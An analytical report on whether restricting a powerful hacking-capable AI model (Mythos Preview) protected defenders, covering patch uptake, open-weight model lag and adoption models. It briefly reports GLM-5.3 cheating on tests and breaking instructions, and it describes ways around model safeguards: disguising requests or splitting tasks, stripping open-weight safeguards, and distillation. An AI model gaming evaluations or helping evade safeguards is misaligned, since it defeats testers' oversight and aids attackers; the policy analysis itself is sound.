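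Other parts of the criticism hold up better. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, as one would expect if findings go unreported for too long. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are valid is also less impressive than it sounds, because it counts known issues and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

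VulnCheck's evidence on attacks is more ambiguous. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in 2026, about 0.5% of the year's total, and says attackers have exploited only two. Garrity concludes that the flaws are of little use to attackers, but a dangerous flaw would also go unexploited if maintainers repaired it before any attacker found it. Attackers also use only a small fraction of flaws from any source. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited high and critical vulnerabilities in the third quarter.

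VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes, and promotes its products at the end of the post. That may explain the tone, but most of its numbers match Anthropic's. Cornelißen has an interest too, since he runs a small AI search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of them and credits careful checking before each report, though such checking is easier with 120 findings than with 38,000.

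### The work that falls on maintainers

In May several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Flaws of high or critical severity took two weeks to patch on average. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel added another 948 potential flaws that needed checking.

Anthropic's main response was the free scanning service it launched in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) explains that maintainers who opt in receive the model's findings by email without human review. Each report describes how to reproduce the flaw and sometimes suggests a fix. Skipping review shortens Anthropic's queue but adds to the maintainers' own. Anthropic recommends the service to teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it does least for the volunteers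 who asked for a slower pace. Findings that nobody has validated do not carry a 90-day deadline.

The quality of these reports is disputed. Professional testers assessed 97 serious findings that an early version of the scanner made across 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on one of the most widely used encryption libraries, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He said a working exploit helps most because an engineer can verify the flaw right away.

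The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl had a much worse experience. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. According to VulnCheck, of the 34 reports that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were undecided. The maintainers had therefore rejected about three-quarters of the reports they had decided on.

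Curl is probably an unusually hard case, because other AI tools had already been used to search it. Testers also check only whether the program misbehaves as the report says, while a maintainer such as Stenberg must also decide whether an attacker could ever make it happen in normal use. Even so, maintainers confirmed 95% of the issues they assessed from the review by the European agencies ENISA and CERT-EU.

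Rejected reports still take time, and curl has changed its rules because so many reports arrive from all sources. Since 26 October it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts. This saves Stenberg from handling them privately, but lets attackers read about a flaw before there is a patch.

### Repairs missing from the ledger

The ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out the repairs Glasswing members make to their own products. Those repairs may well be the larger part of the benefit. By May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but Anthropic did not say how many had been fixed in total.

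The best evidence comes from Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Most copies of Firefox update themselves, so hundreds of millions of people got these repairs without having to do anything. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81 flaws that earlier AI testing had missed.

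Cloudflare's customers are in a similar position. The company found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them as high or critical. It runs the software on its own machines, so a repair protects every customer at once. Anthropic reported how many bugs Cloudflare found but not how many it had fixed.

Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release, but its customers have to install them on their own firewalls. The company also depends on code that other people write. It had had Mythos since April, but in October intruders took control of 24 Palo Alto firewalls through a flaw in PHP, a programming language that the firewalls' management pages use, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*.

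### What a patch tells an attacker

A program may contain millions of lines, but an attacker who studies a patch has to read only the ones that changed. If the maintainers added a check on the length of a message, the old version probably mishandles long messages. The attacker then runs the old version, sends it long messages and adjusts them until the attack works.

AI makes it much faster to turn a fix into an attack. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* describes a test in May by researchers who knew that Drupal, a program for running websites, was about to publish a critical fix. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, watch for the change, rebuild the vulnerable system and help write an attack. This took 51 minutes, although Claude got stuck once and a person had to step in. The author estimates that an expert would have needed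 at least a couple of days without AI.

Real attackers are slower than that but still quick. In Rapid7's third-quarter data, exploitation of high-severity flaws began an average of three days after disclosure, and 71% of all the exploitation Rapid7 tracked began within a week. One example is a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages groups of virtual machines. According to SC Media's *Patched VMware vCenter bug targeted in ransomware campaigns*, the patch came out on 29 July, attackers were using the flaw by 3 August, and ransomware gangs had joined them by mid-September.

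Owners take far longer to fix flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for others. The data are from February 2026, before Glasswing, so owners may have sped up since. A Cloud Security Alliance survey suggests faster repairs, with 83% of 900 organisations saying they fix serious flaws within a week. But the organisations assessed themselves, and the survey's sponsor sells security software.

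The least protected organisations are also among the slowest to fix flaws. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports on 1,293 customers of Detectify, a company that tests systems for flaws over the internet. Public bodies fixed 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days, compared with 46.2% at consumer goods companies. Detectify had already told its customers about these flaws, so old equipment and slow purchasing are more likely causes of the delay than lack of knowledge.

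Criminals profit from such delays for years. IT Brew's *Old vulnerabilities continue to be a blind spot for organizations* (2026) cites research on underground markets, where 70% of the exploits buyers requested targeted flaws more than two years old.

An example with invented numbers shows how a patch can leave a slow installer worse off. Suppose a hospital will use a program for five more years, and each year attackers have a 2% chance of finding a certain flaw in it on their own and using it against the hospital. Without a patch, the total risk over the five years is about 10%. Suppose publishing the patch raises the risk to 10% a month for anyone who hasn't installed it. If the hospital installs the patch within two days, its risk is below 1%, but if it takes 87 days, its risk is 26%. The patch makes the hospital safer only if the hospital installs it within about a month.

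The comparison changes if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway. If they had a 20% chance of finding it each year without a patch, they would have a 67% chance over five years, and a hospital that took ten months to install a published patch would still be slightly better off. Publishing patches therefore harms slow installers most while attackers lack a model like Mythos, which is when insiders are producing patches fastest.

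### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, which runs on roughly 70% of websites, became the clearest test so far of how a repair spreads. Researchers at the security firm Calif found them in August with help from OpenAI's project for repairing open-source software. PHP's maintainers had known about some of the underlying problems for two years but had not treated them as urgent. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the PHP team has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

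They planned to publish the patch on 21 October. Someone leaked details the day before, and Amazon later found that an attacker had tried to exploit the flaws on one of its decoy systems on 17 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before publication, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and then millions.

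IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* measured who installed the patch. IPinfo, which collects data about internet addresses, checked each day which PHP version 87,865 working websites reported, starting with sites that didn't yet show a fixed version on 22 October.

| Who runs the server | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
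| Hosting companies that update PHP for their customers | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Website owners, on rented cloud servers | 12.5% | 22.7% |

These figures are minimums, because some suppliers repair PHP without changing the version number. IPinfo thinks such hidden repairs explain only a small part of the gap. Most of the cloud sites that stayed vulnerable were already out of date when the flaws became public.

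For the older PHP versions 7.4 to 8.1, the maintainers changed the source code but issued no new release. They provided no fix for 5.4 to 7.3, even though the announcement had made the flaw known to attackers. IPinfo followed 265,141 sites on these older versions and found that 2.8% moved to a fixed version within two weeks.

The flaws were hard to exploit. An attack that works on one server usually fails on the next, because it depends on how the owner has set up PHP. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly on Palo Alto firewalls. Most owners who were slow to patch therefore seem to have escaped harm this time, though some break-ins may still come to light. Precautions also caused disruption. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Britain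 took 32 government services offline, largely to be safe while staff updated them.

Even a diligent owner can't always install a patch as soon as it is released. Most people get the programming language Java from a distributor rather than from the project that maintains it. The project fixed a serious flaw on 17 November. Two days later, according to GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026), Ubuntu and Amazon had passed the fix on to their users, but Red Hat hadn't, and Debian had done so only in its test version. Distributors may also not yet have passed on fixes for some of the flaws that Anthropic counts as patched.

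Installing patches faster also carries a risk, even for experts. In November the US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had stopped some systems from restarting during an outage of the NSA's internal network.

### Who measurably gained

The clearest beneficiaries are people who didn't have to install anything themselves, such as Firefox users and website owners whose hosting company updates PHP for them. During the PHP emergency, Cloudflare also switched on protection about nine hours before the announcement, even for customers on its free plan. Many of these people have no access to the restricted capability, but insiders' repairs can still protect them.

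Organisations that repair their own code gained too. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By about the end of that period, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Businesses could fix their own code without waiting for volunteers. But they were using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, so their success doesn't support restricting Mythos.

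Any gain is harder to show for organisations that run their own servers, and they may get repairs later than customers whose copies the vendor hosts. This happened with a flaw in ServiceNow, a program that companies use to manage internal requests, although nothing suggests that a restricted model found it. SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release* reports that ServiceNow repaired the copies it hosts within about a day of hearing about the flaw in April. Customers who ran their own copies got the patch on 13 July, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by 17 July.

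One guess in the earlier example was that outsiders removed 70% of their exposure to shared flaws by installing patches in time. IPinfo's figures can replace it. If the share is 96%, as on managed hosting, outsiders' risk falls by 29%. If it is 23%, as on the cloud servers, their risk falls by only 7%, and a rise in attacks of about 7% would cancel the gain. For the sites on old versions of PHP, the risk falls by less than 1%. One flaw is weak evidence for such estimates, and IPinfo counted websites rather than break-ins, but the difference between the groups is too large to be a measurement error.

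All of this evidence is about repairs. Nobody has yet shown that fewer hospitals or water companies were hacked because Microsoft or the Linux developers had access to Mythos.

Owners can move quickly when delay has immediate consequences. In October Google announced that its Chrome browser would soon stop trusting a certificate that many American universities' websites relied on. A week before the change took full effect, 88% of the university addresses that IPinfo checked still used it, and a week later 9% did. A security patch has no such deadline, so an owner who ignores it may notice nothing until somebody breaks in.

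## Whether attackers are slowed or only delayed

An owner who takes three months to install a patch is in less danger if few attackers can exploit the flaw during those months. New tools tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. A few groups adopt them first, adoption speeds up as others copy them, and it levels off once nearly everyone who wants the tool has it. A restriction that only delays attackers shifts the whole curve later, while one that slows them makes it less steep. Restriction might also keep some attackers from ever using the capability, which would lower the level at which the curve flattens.

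### What each effect is worth

Suppose 1,000 attacker groups will eventually use a capability and 10 of them have it at the start. The number using it after t months is

N(t) = 1000 / (1 + 99e^(−0.5t))

Here 0.5 is the monthly growth rate, so the number of groups with the capability grows by about 65% a month while that number is small. The formula gives 169 groups after six months and 803 after a year. A group-month is one group using the capability for one month. Without restriction, attackers get about 3,200 group-months of use in the first year, 14,800 in the first two years and 50,800 in the first five. The table shows how much of that use each effect would prevent.

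| Effect of restriction | Avoided in one year | Avoided in two years | Avoided in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start delayed by six months | 2,900 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Growth rate halved to 0.25 | 2,500 | 8,300 | 9,200 |
| Ceiling lowered to 800 groups | 350 | 2,600 | 9,800 |

The six-month delay avoids 6,000 group-months of use because each of the 1,000 groups loses six months. Halving the growth rate avoids more in total, about 9,200, because adoption takes twice as long. But the delay avoids slightly more in the first year, when defenders most need time. A lower ceiling avoids little at first, then another 200 group-months every month for as long as it lasts.

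Slowing attackers works much better if it begins early. If 100 groups already have the capability, halving the growth rate avoids only about 4,600 group-months, less than the six-month delay avoids. A temporary slowdown also achieves much less than a permanent one. Halving the growth rate for six months avoids about 2,900 group-months, roughly the same as a three-month delay. Anthropic can keep the growth rate down only until somebody else publishes an equal model, so any slowdown it achieves will probably amount to a delay.

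### Why a capability spreads while the leaders pull ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why others can usually build an equally capable model before long. Chips improve, so each dollar buys more calculations, and training methods improve, so a given level of performance requires fewer calculations. They cite estimates that AI chips doubled their calculations per dollar about every two years, and that better methods halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months.

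If both trends held for a model that cost $100 million to train, an equally capable one would cost about $8 million two years later. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more developers can afford a given capability. But anyone with $100 million could then train a model that would have cost nearly $1.3 billion at the start. This is the performance effect, and it benefits the biggest spenders most. The capability therefore spreads while the leaders develop better ones, and their lead grows if they also increase their spending or keep their best methods secret.

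Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an example of the performance effect in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had real protections and no attack path planted by its designers. However, it had no security staff to respond to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

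Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. This gives defenders a lasting advantage only where a better model makes a difference, and the paper also points out that many uses of AI have a ceiling beyond which further improvement adds little. An attacker who can already break into a clinic's network doesn't need a better model, and better defenses protect the clinic only if someone installs them.

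The cost of training a model matters less once its developer publishes the weights, because everyone else can then use the model without paying to train it. Attackers therefore only have to wait until one developer can afford to train a model like Mythos and is willing to publish its weights.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In The Last Ones, a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI trusts this second comparison less, because it has few simulated networks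 and a model can get stuck in one for reasons other than a lack of hacking skill.

Epoch AI measures general ability by combining many benchmarks into one index. Its newest estimate for hacking alone, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

| Source | Open-weight models | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
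| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

AISI's figures suggest that the gap narrowed between 2025 and the middle of 2026. Barry used a different set of tests, so his figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Open-weight models seem to have recently trailed by four to seven months at hacking, and they may be further behind in hacking than in general ability.

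AISI estimated that a long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek didn't get as far. A criminal who can make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude may not need the best model, at least for tasks that the weaker one sometimes completes.

These figures measure when an equally capable model becomes available, and most attackers start using it later than that. They also describe steady progress better than sudden jumps. AISI warned that its result did not predict when an open-weight model would match the jump Mythos Preview made in April.

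### Whether anyone had matched Mythos Preview by December 2026

GPT-5.5, a closed rival, matched Mythos Preview on The Last Ones within weeks, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June GPT-5.5-Cyber beat even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. But OpenAI also vetted the users of its cyber models, so these models did not give attackers an equally capable tool without safeguards.

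Open-weight models took longer. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the results, and The Decoder reports that the model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

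GLM-5.3 came much closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai warned about the model's skill at exploiting flaws and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. A month after the planned release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote on Anthropic's behalf in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

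The main evidence comes from two exploit-writing tests. One uses known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The other is an internal Anthropic test in which a model has to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of the internal tasks, so GLM-5.3's result was a jump from GLM-5.2's.

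Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it sells closed models and would benefit from rules against open ones. But saying that a free model matches the one it called too dangerous to release is also poor advertising for Anthropic. The American testing centre separately found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an outside tester, Irregular, saw the model carry out multistage attacks, though it also broke instructions in other tests. This rule-breaking is a reason to be careful with any score that the testers did not check for cheating.

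Barry's estimate suggests a slightly weaker model, since six to seven months before August was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits but not across the wider range of security tasks in Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's comparison is more relevant to whether the restriction still keeps much from attackers, because exploit writing was the main capability Anthropic held back.

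*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 was given the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 in computing, the model produced an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. It did this for six recent versions of the browser. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) that the same approach failed against Chrome, even after the researchers had spent about $100,000.

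Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights by about the end of August, at least three months before the period in which Anthropic had forecast that many companies would have such models. The forecast was less accurate about the number of companies, since Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0% in Anthropic's comparison, but attackers need only one such model. Defenders had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

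Not all of that time was due to the restriction. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to the public in April, attackers would still have had to get past its filters and monitoring. Z.ai may or may not have caught up sooner if it had been able to study the model. Five months is therefore closer to the restriction's maximum effect, on an attacker with no other way to get the capability, than to its average effect.

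### How much smaller models could already do

Some people doubt that there was much to delay. In April the security company AISLE took several flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models, including the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder. Only the larger gpt-oss model identified the whole chain of errors, and another model rated the code robust.

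AISLE gave the models a lot of help by picking out the faulty function from a large operating system and explaining where the incoming data came from. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of searching a haystack. AISLE then told the models which of FreeBSD's protections were missing and asked how an attacker might use the flaw. They gave sensible answers, but none came up with Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest part. Fort accepts that the test doesn't show the models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

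The models also raised too many false alarms. AISLE gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. A defender who used such a model to search a whole operating system would be overwhelmed by false reports. An attacker would be too, but could rule them out by trying to exploit them.

AISLE concludes that the system built around a model matters more than the model. AISLE built such a system, so the conclusion suits its business, although it published its transcripts for others to check. Its follow-up, *System Over Model*, gives the models less help. A simple tool that scans entire programs found the same FreeBSD flaw with equally small models, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The new bugs are the better evidence, because AISLE already knew about the old one.

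A more recent test shows how much the ranking depends on the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that another security company, A Security, planted flaws in web applications and had seven models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, finding 93% of the flaws in every run, ahead of closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It was one of the models that scored zero in Anthropic's comparison. A Security ran every model inside its own product and didn't test Mythos.

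AISLE's results weaken the case for restriction in one respect. In April, attackers with some expertise could already search for flaws with tools that nobody could take away from them. Holding back Mythos Preview could delay their using it to write exploits, but could do little to hinder their search for flaws.

### Other ways around a restriction

An attacker can get the capability before an open-weight model offers it, and the most damaging way is to steal the weights of a restricted model. The thief then has a copy that the developer can't monitor or switch off. A government that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so theft may give one powerful group an early start without changing when other attackers get the capability. If the thief published the weights, the whole restriction would end at once.

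Unauthorised access is easier and less valuable. An attacker uses an insider's account or a contractor's login and loses access when the developer notices, so this adds a few attackers for a limited time.

Developers can also copy a model by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model to give similar ones. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 accused foreign companies of doing this and claimed that the copies never fully match the originals. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replies that this was true until a few months earlier but is no longer always true, and gives the hacking skill of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

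Restriction has the best chance of slowing the spread of a capability, rather than only delaying it, when developers rely on copying another model's answers. Copying takes a great many answers, and outsiders have few chances to collect them from a model with 200 vetted users. Filters on public models also help, because copiers can't train on exploits the model refuses to write. The Decoder suggests that reliance on copying may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at writing exploits. If so, open-weight developers have to train for this skill themselves. Judging by GLM-5.3, they may be able to do so within months.

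Attackers' remaining route is to misuse a public model by disguising what they want or breaking a task into parts that look harmless. This gets them less than an unguarded Mythos would, but it's available immediately, and restricting the strongest model doesn't stop it.

### States, criminals and novices

Government hacking groups probably lose the least time. They have people who can already write exploits, and they have the best chance of stealing a restricted model. Some may also have authorized access, as the National Security Agency does. In Commey's illustrative figures, well-equipped attackers waited about a year on average for an adequate substitute, but a group that stole one would wait less.

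The restriction affects organised criminals more, though a brilliant exploit on its own is of little use to them. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most of them back. A private model could help them with many tasks, from breaking into a network to staying there and moving through it. They need a competent model that nobody monitors more than they need the best one. By this reasoning, the release of GLM-5.2 in June mattered more to them than Anthropic's decision in April, and restricting Mythos would delay ransomware gangs less than the lag in exploit writing suggests.

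Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily GLM-5.2's safeguards could be removed. He also said that many of the exploits and malicious programs AI had produced so far weren't very good. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the model costs about half as much to run as comparable American ones.

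Restriction slows novices most, because they have the most to gain from an unguarded model and the fewest ways to get one. Even an open-weight release doesn't reach all of them at once. Tom's Hardware notes that running GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed takes an enormous amount of computing power. A novice could rent that power or use the smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. In one of Anthropic's tests, Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a security researcher's attention. A beginner might not have known what to ask for or whether the result worked.

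Counting groups can therefore make restriction look more effective than it is. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 groups in the earlier example work for governments, and restriction delays them by one month and the other 980 by six months. Restriction then prevents 5,900 group-months of use, compared with 6,000 if every group were delayed by six months. But if each government group does as much harm as 100 of the others, those 20 groups would cause about two-thirds of all the harm, and restriction would prevent only 44% as much harm as a six-month delay for everyone.

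Some defenders have little to fear from governments. A dental practice is much more likely to be attacked by a novice or a ransomware gang, and a restriction that delays them by six months protects it well for that time. The same restriction protects a foreign ministry far less, because governments are more likely to target it.

### Attacks in 2026

Attackers used AI in 2026. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that by mid-August suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in one Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the American government and wants it to invest faster in AI for attack and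 defence, so it has a reason to stress such cases.

These attacks are weak evidence of what the restriction achieved. The Jakarta Post doesn't name the models used in the three it mentions. The operations in Asia took place before Z.ai's planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, so the hackers must have used something else, perhaps a public model or one of their own. Booz Allen also notes that Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI in the autumn of 2025, months before it announced Mythos Preview. Attackers evidently don't need the strongest model to get useful help, but they might have done more damage with it.

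The absence of a disaster is just as hard to interpret. In early autumn Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had changed. He expected open models to speed up existing trends in cybercrime, not to cause a sudden break. Critical flaws, including those in PHP, then appeared in a run that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word.

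His argument has two weaknesses. First, an S-shaped curve looks flat at the beginning. In the earlier example, only 27 of the 1,000 groups have the capability after two months, which is about how long GLM-5.3 had been available when Lambert reconsidered. Second, defenders had nearly five months to prepare before the model came out. Mozilla, for instance, had already repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox. A quiet September might mean that the model wasn't very dangerous, or that the delay had worked.

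Black October doesn't show whether the restriction slowed attackers or only delayed them, either. Defenders found the PHP flaws with help from OpenAI, and one would expect a wave of newly announced flaws if defenders were searching harder. It matters more whether attackers exploit flaws faster or break into more organisations than before. A sharp rise in such attacks after August among organisations that hadn't changed their defences would be some evidence that the restriction had been holding attackers back. But researchers would need to know which models the attackers used, and Z.ai has no record of what attackers do with GLM-5.3 on their own computers.

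## Whether a head start leaves lasting protection

Even if restriction only delays attackers, some of defenders' work in the meantime lasts. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox before GLM-5.3 came out. Someone who downloaded that model in September could not use it to find those flaws in an up-to-date copy of the browser. A fixed flaw normally stays fixed unless the patch was faulty, as Microsoft's first SharePoint patch was in 2025.

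How much protection a head start gives depends on how many other flaws remain, how quickly programmers add new ones, and whether attackers would have found the ones that defenders repaired. Suppose defenders repair 400 flaws in a program during their head start, and attackers then find 100 of the original flaws at random. On average, 60 of those 100 still work if the program started with 1,000 flaws, and 99.6 still work if it started with 100,000.

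Sixty working flaws are still more than most attackers need. But if finding each flaw costs $1,000 in computing, the average cost of finding a working flaw has risen to about $1,670, which may put off some criminals. With the larger pool, it has risen to only $1,004.

### Whether old code runs out of flaws

Security researchers were arguing about how many undiscovered flaws software contains long before AI could search for them. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla reasoned that if finding and repairing flaws was making software safer, people should find fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it aged. He found no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only in the 1999 group. Even when he pooled all the data, which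 exaggerates any decline, people took years to find half the flaws; the paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.

Rescorla also weighed the harm that publishing a flaw does to people who haven't installed the patch. Let p be the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw, C₁ the damage attackers do while only they know about it, and C₂ the damage they do after it becomes public. Publishing then reduces the expected damage only if

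p × (C₁ + C₂) > C₂

For a browser that updates itself, C₂ is small. If C₁ is five times C₂, publishing is worthwhile when p is above 17%. For a router that owners rarely update, C₂ might be five times C₁, and publishing would be worthwhile only if p were above 83%. Rescorla accepted that automatic patching would strengthen the case for publishing. He also limited his argument to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and acknowledged that automatic discovery might well be worth the effort.

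A year later, Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion about OpenBSD in *Milk or Wine*. They chose it because its developers had long made security a priority, so if even OpenBSD wasn't improving, other systems probably weren't either. They took 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and traced each to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study began in May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and a statistical model estimated that people had found about 68% of them by the end. Progress was slow, though, and it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws.

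Ozment and Schechter attribute some of the disagreement to Rescorla's database, which often failed to list the older versions that a flaw affected. But as Rescorla had noted, that error makes flaws look younger than they are and exaggerates any decline, so correcting it would not obviously reverse his result. The studies' different lengths probably explain the disagreement better. The decline in OpenBSD became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, while two of Rescorla's four programs had been out for only about three years when his data ended. OpenBSD's developers had also searched unusually hard for flaws.

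A fall in reports can also mean that people have stopped looking, and neither study could measure how hard they looked. A low count can mislead because a project with few known flaws may not have spent much effort on finding them. In the encryption library OpenSSL, for example, a serious flaw called Heartbleed became public in 2014. By the end of 2016, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities and greatly simplified its code.

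The improvement in OpenBSD seems to have continued. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended Ozment and Schechter's study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became more secure. But the flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD in 2026 was 27 years old. It was there for most of the original study, and nobody reported it for another two decades. The original estimate of 68% therefore describes the flaws that people could find at the time, and a better searcher can find flaws that they could not.

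### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2017 two studies tried to measure rediscovery, the independent discovery of a flaw that someone else already knows about. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. CyberScoop reports that they put the chance of someone else finding and disclosing one of these flaws at 5.7% a year, or about 25% over five years at a constant rate. According to *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), a quarter of the flaws lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

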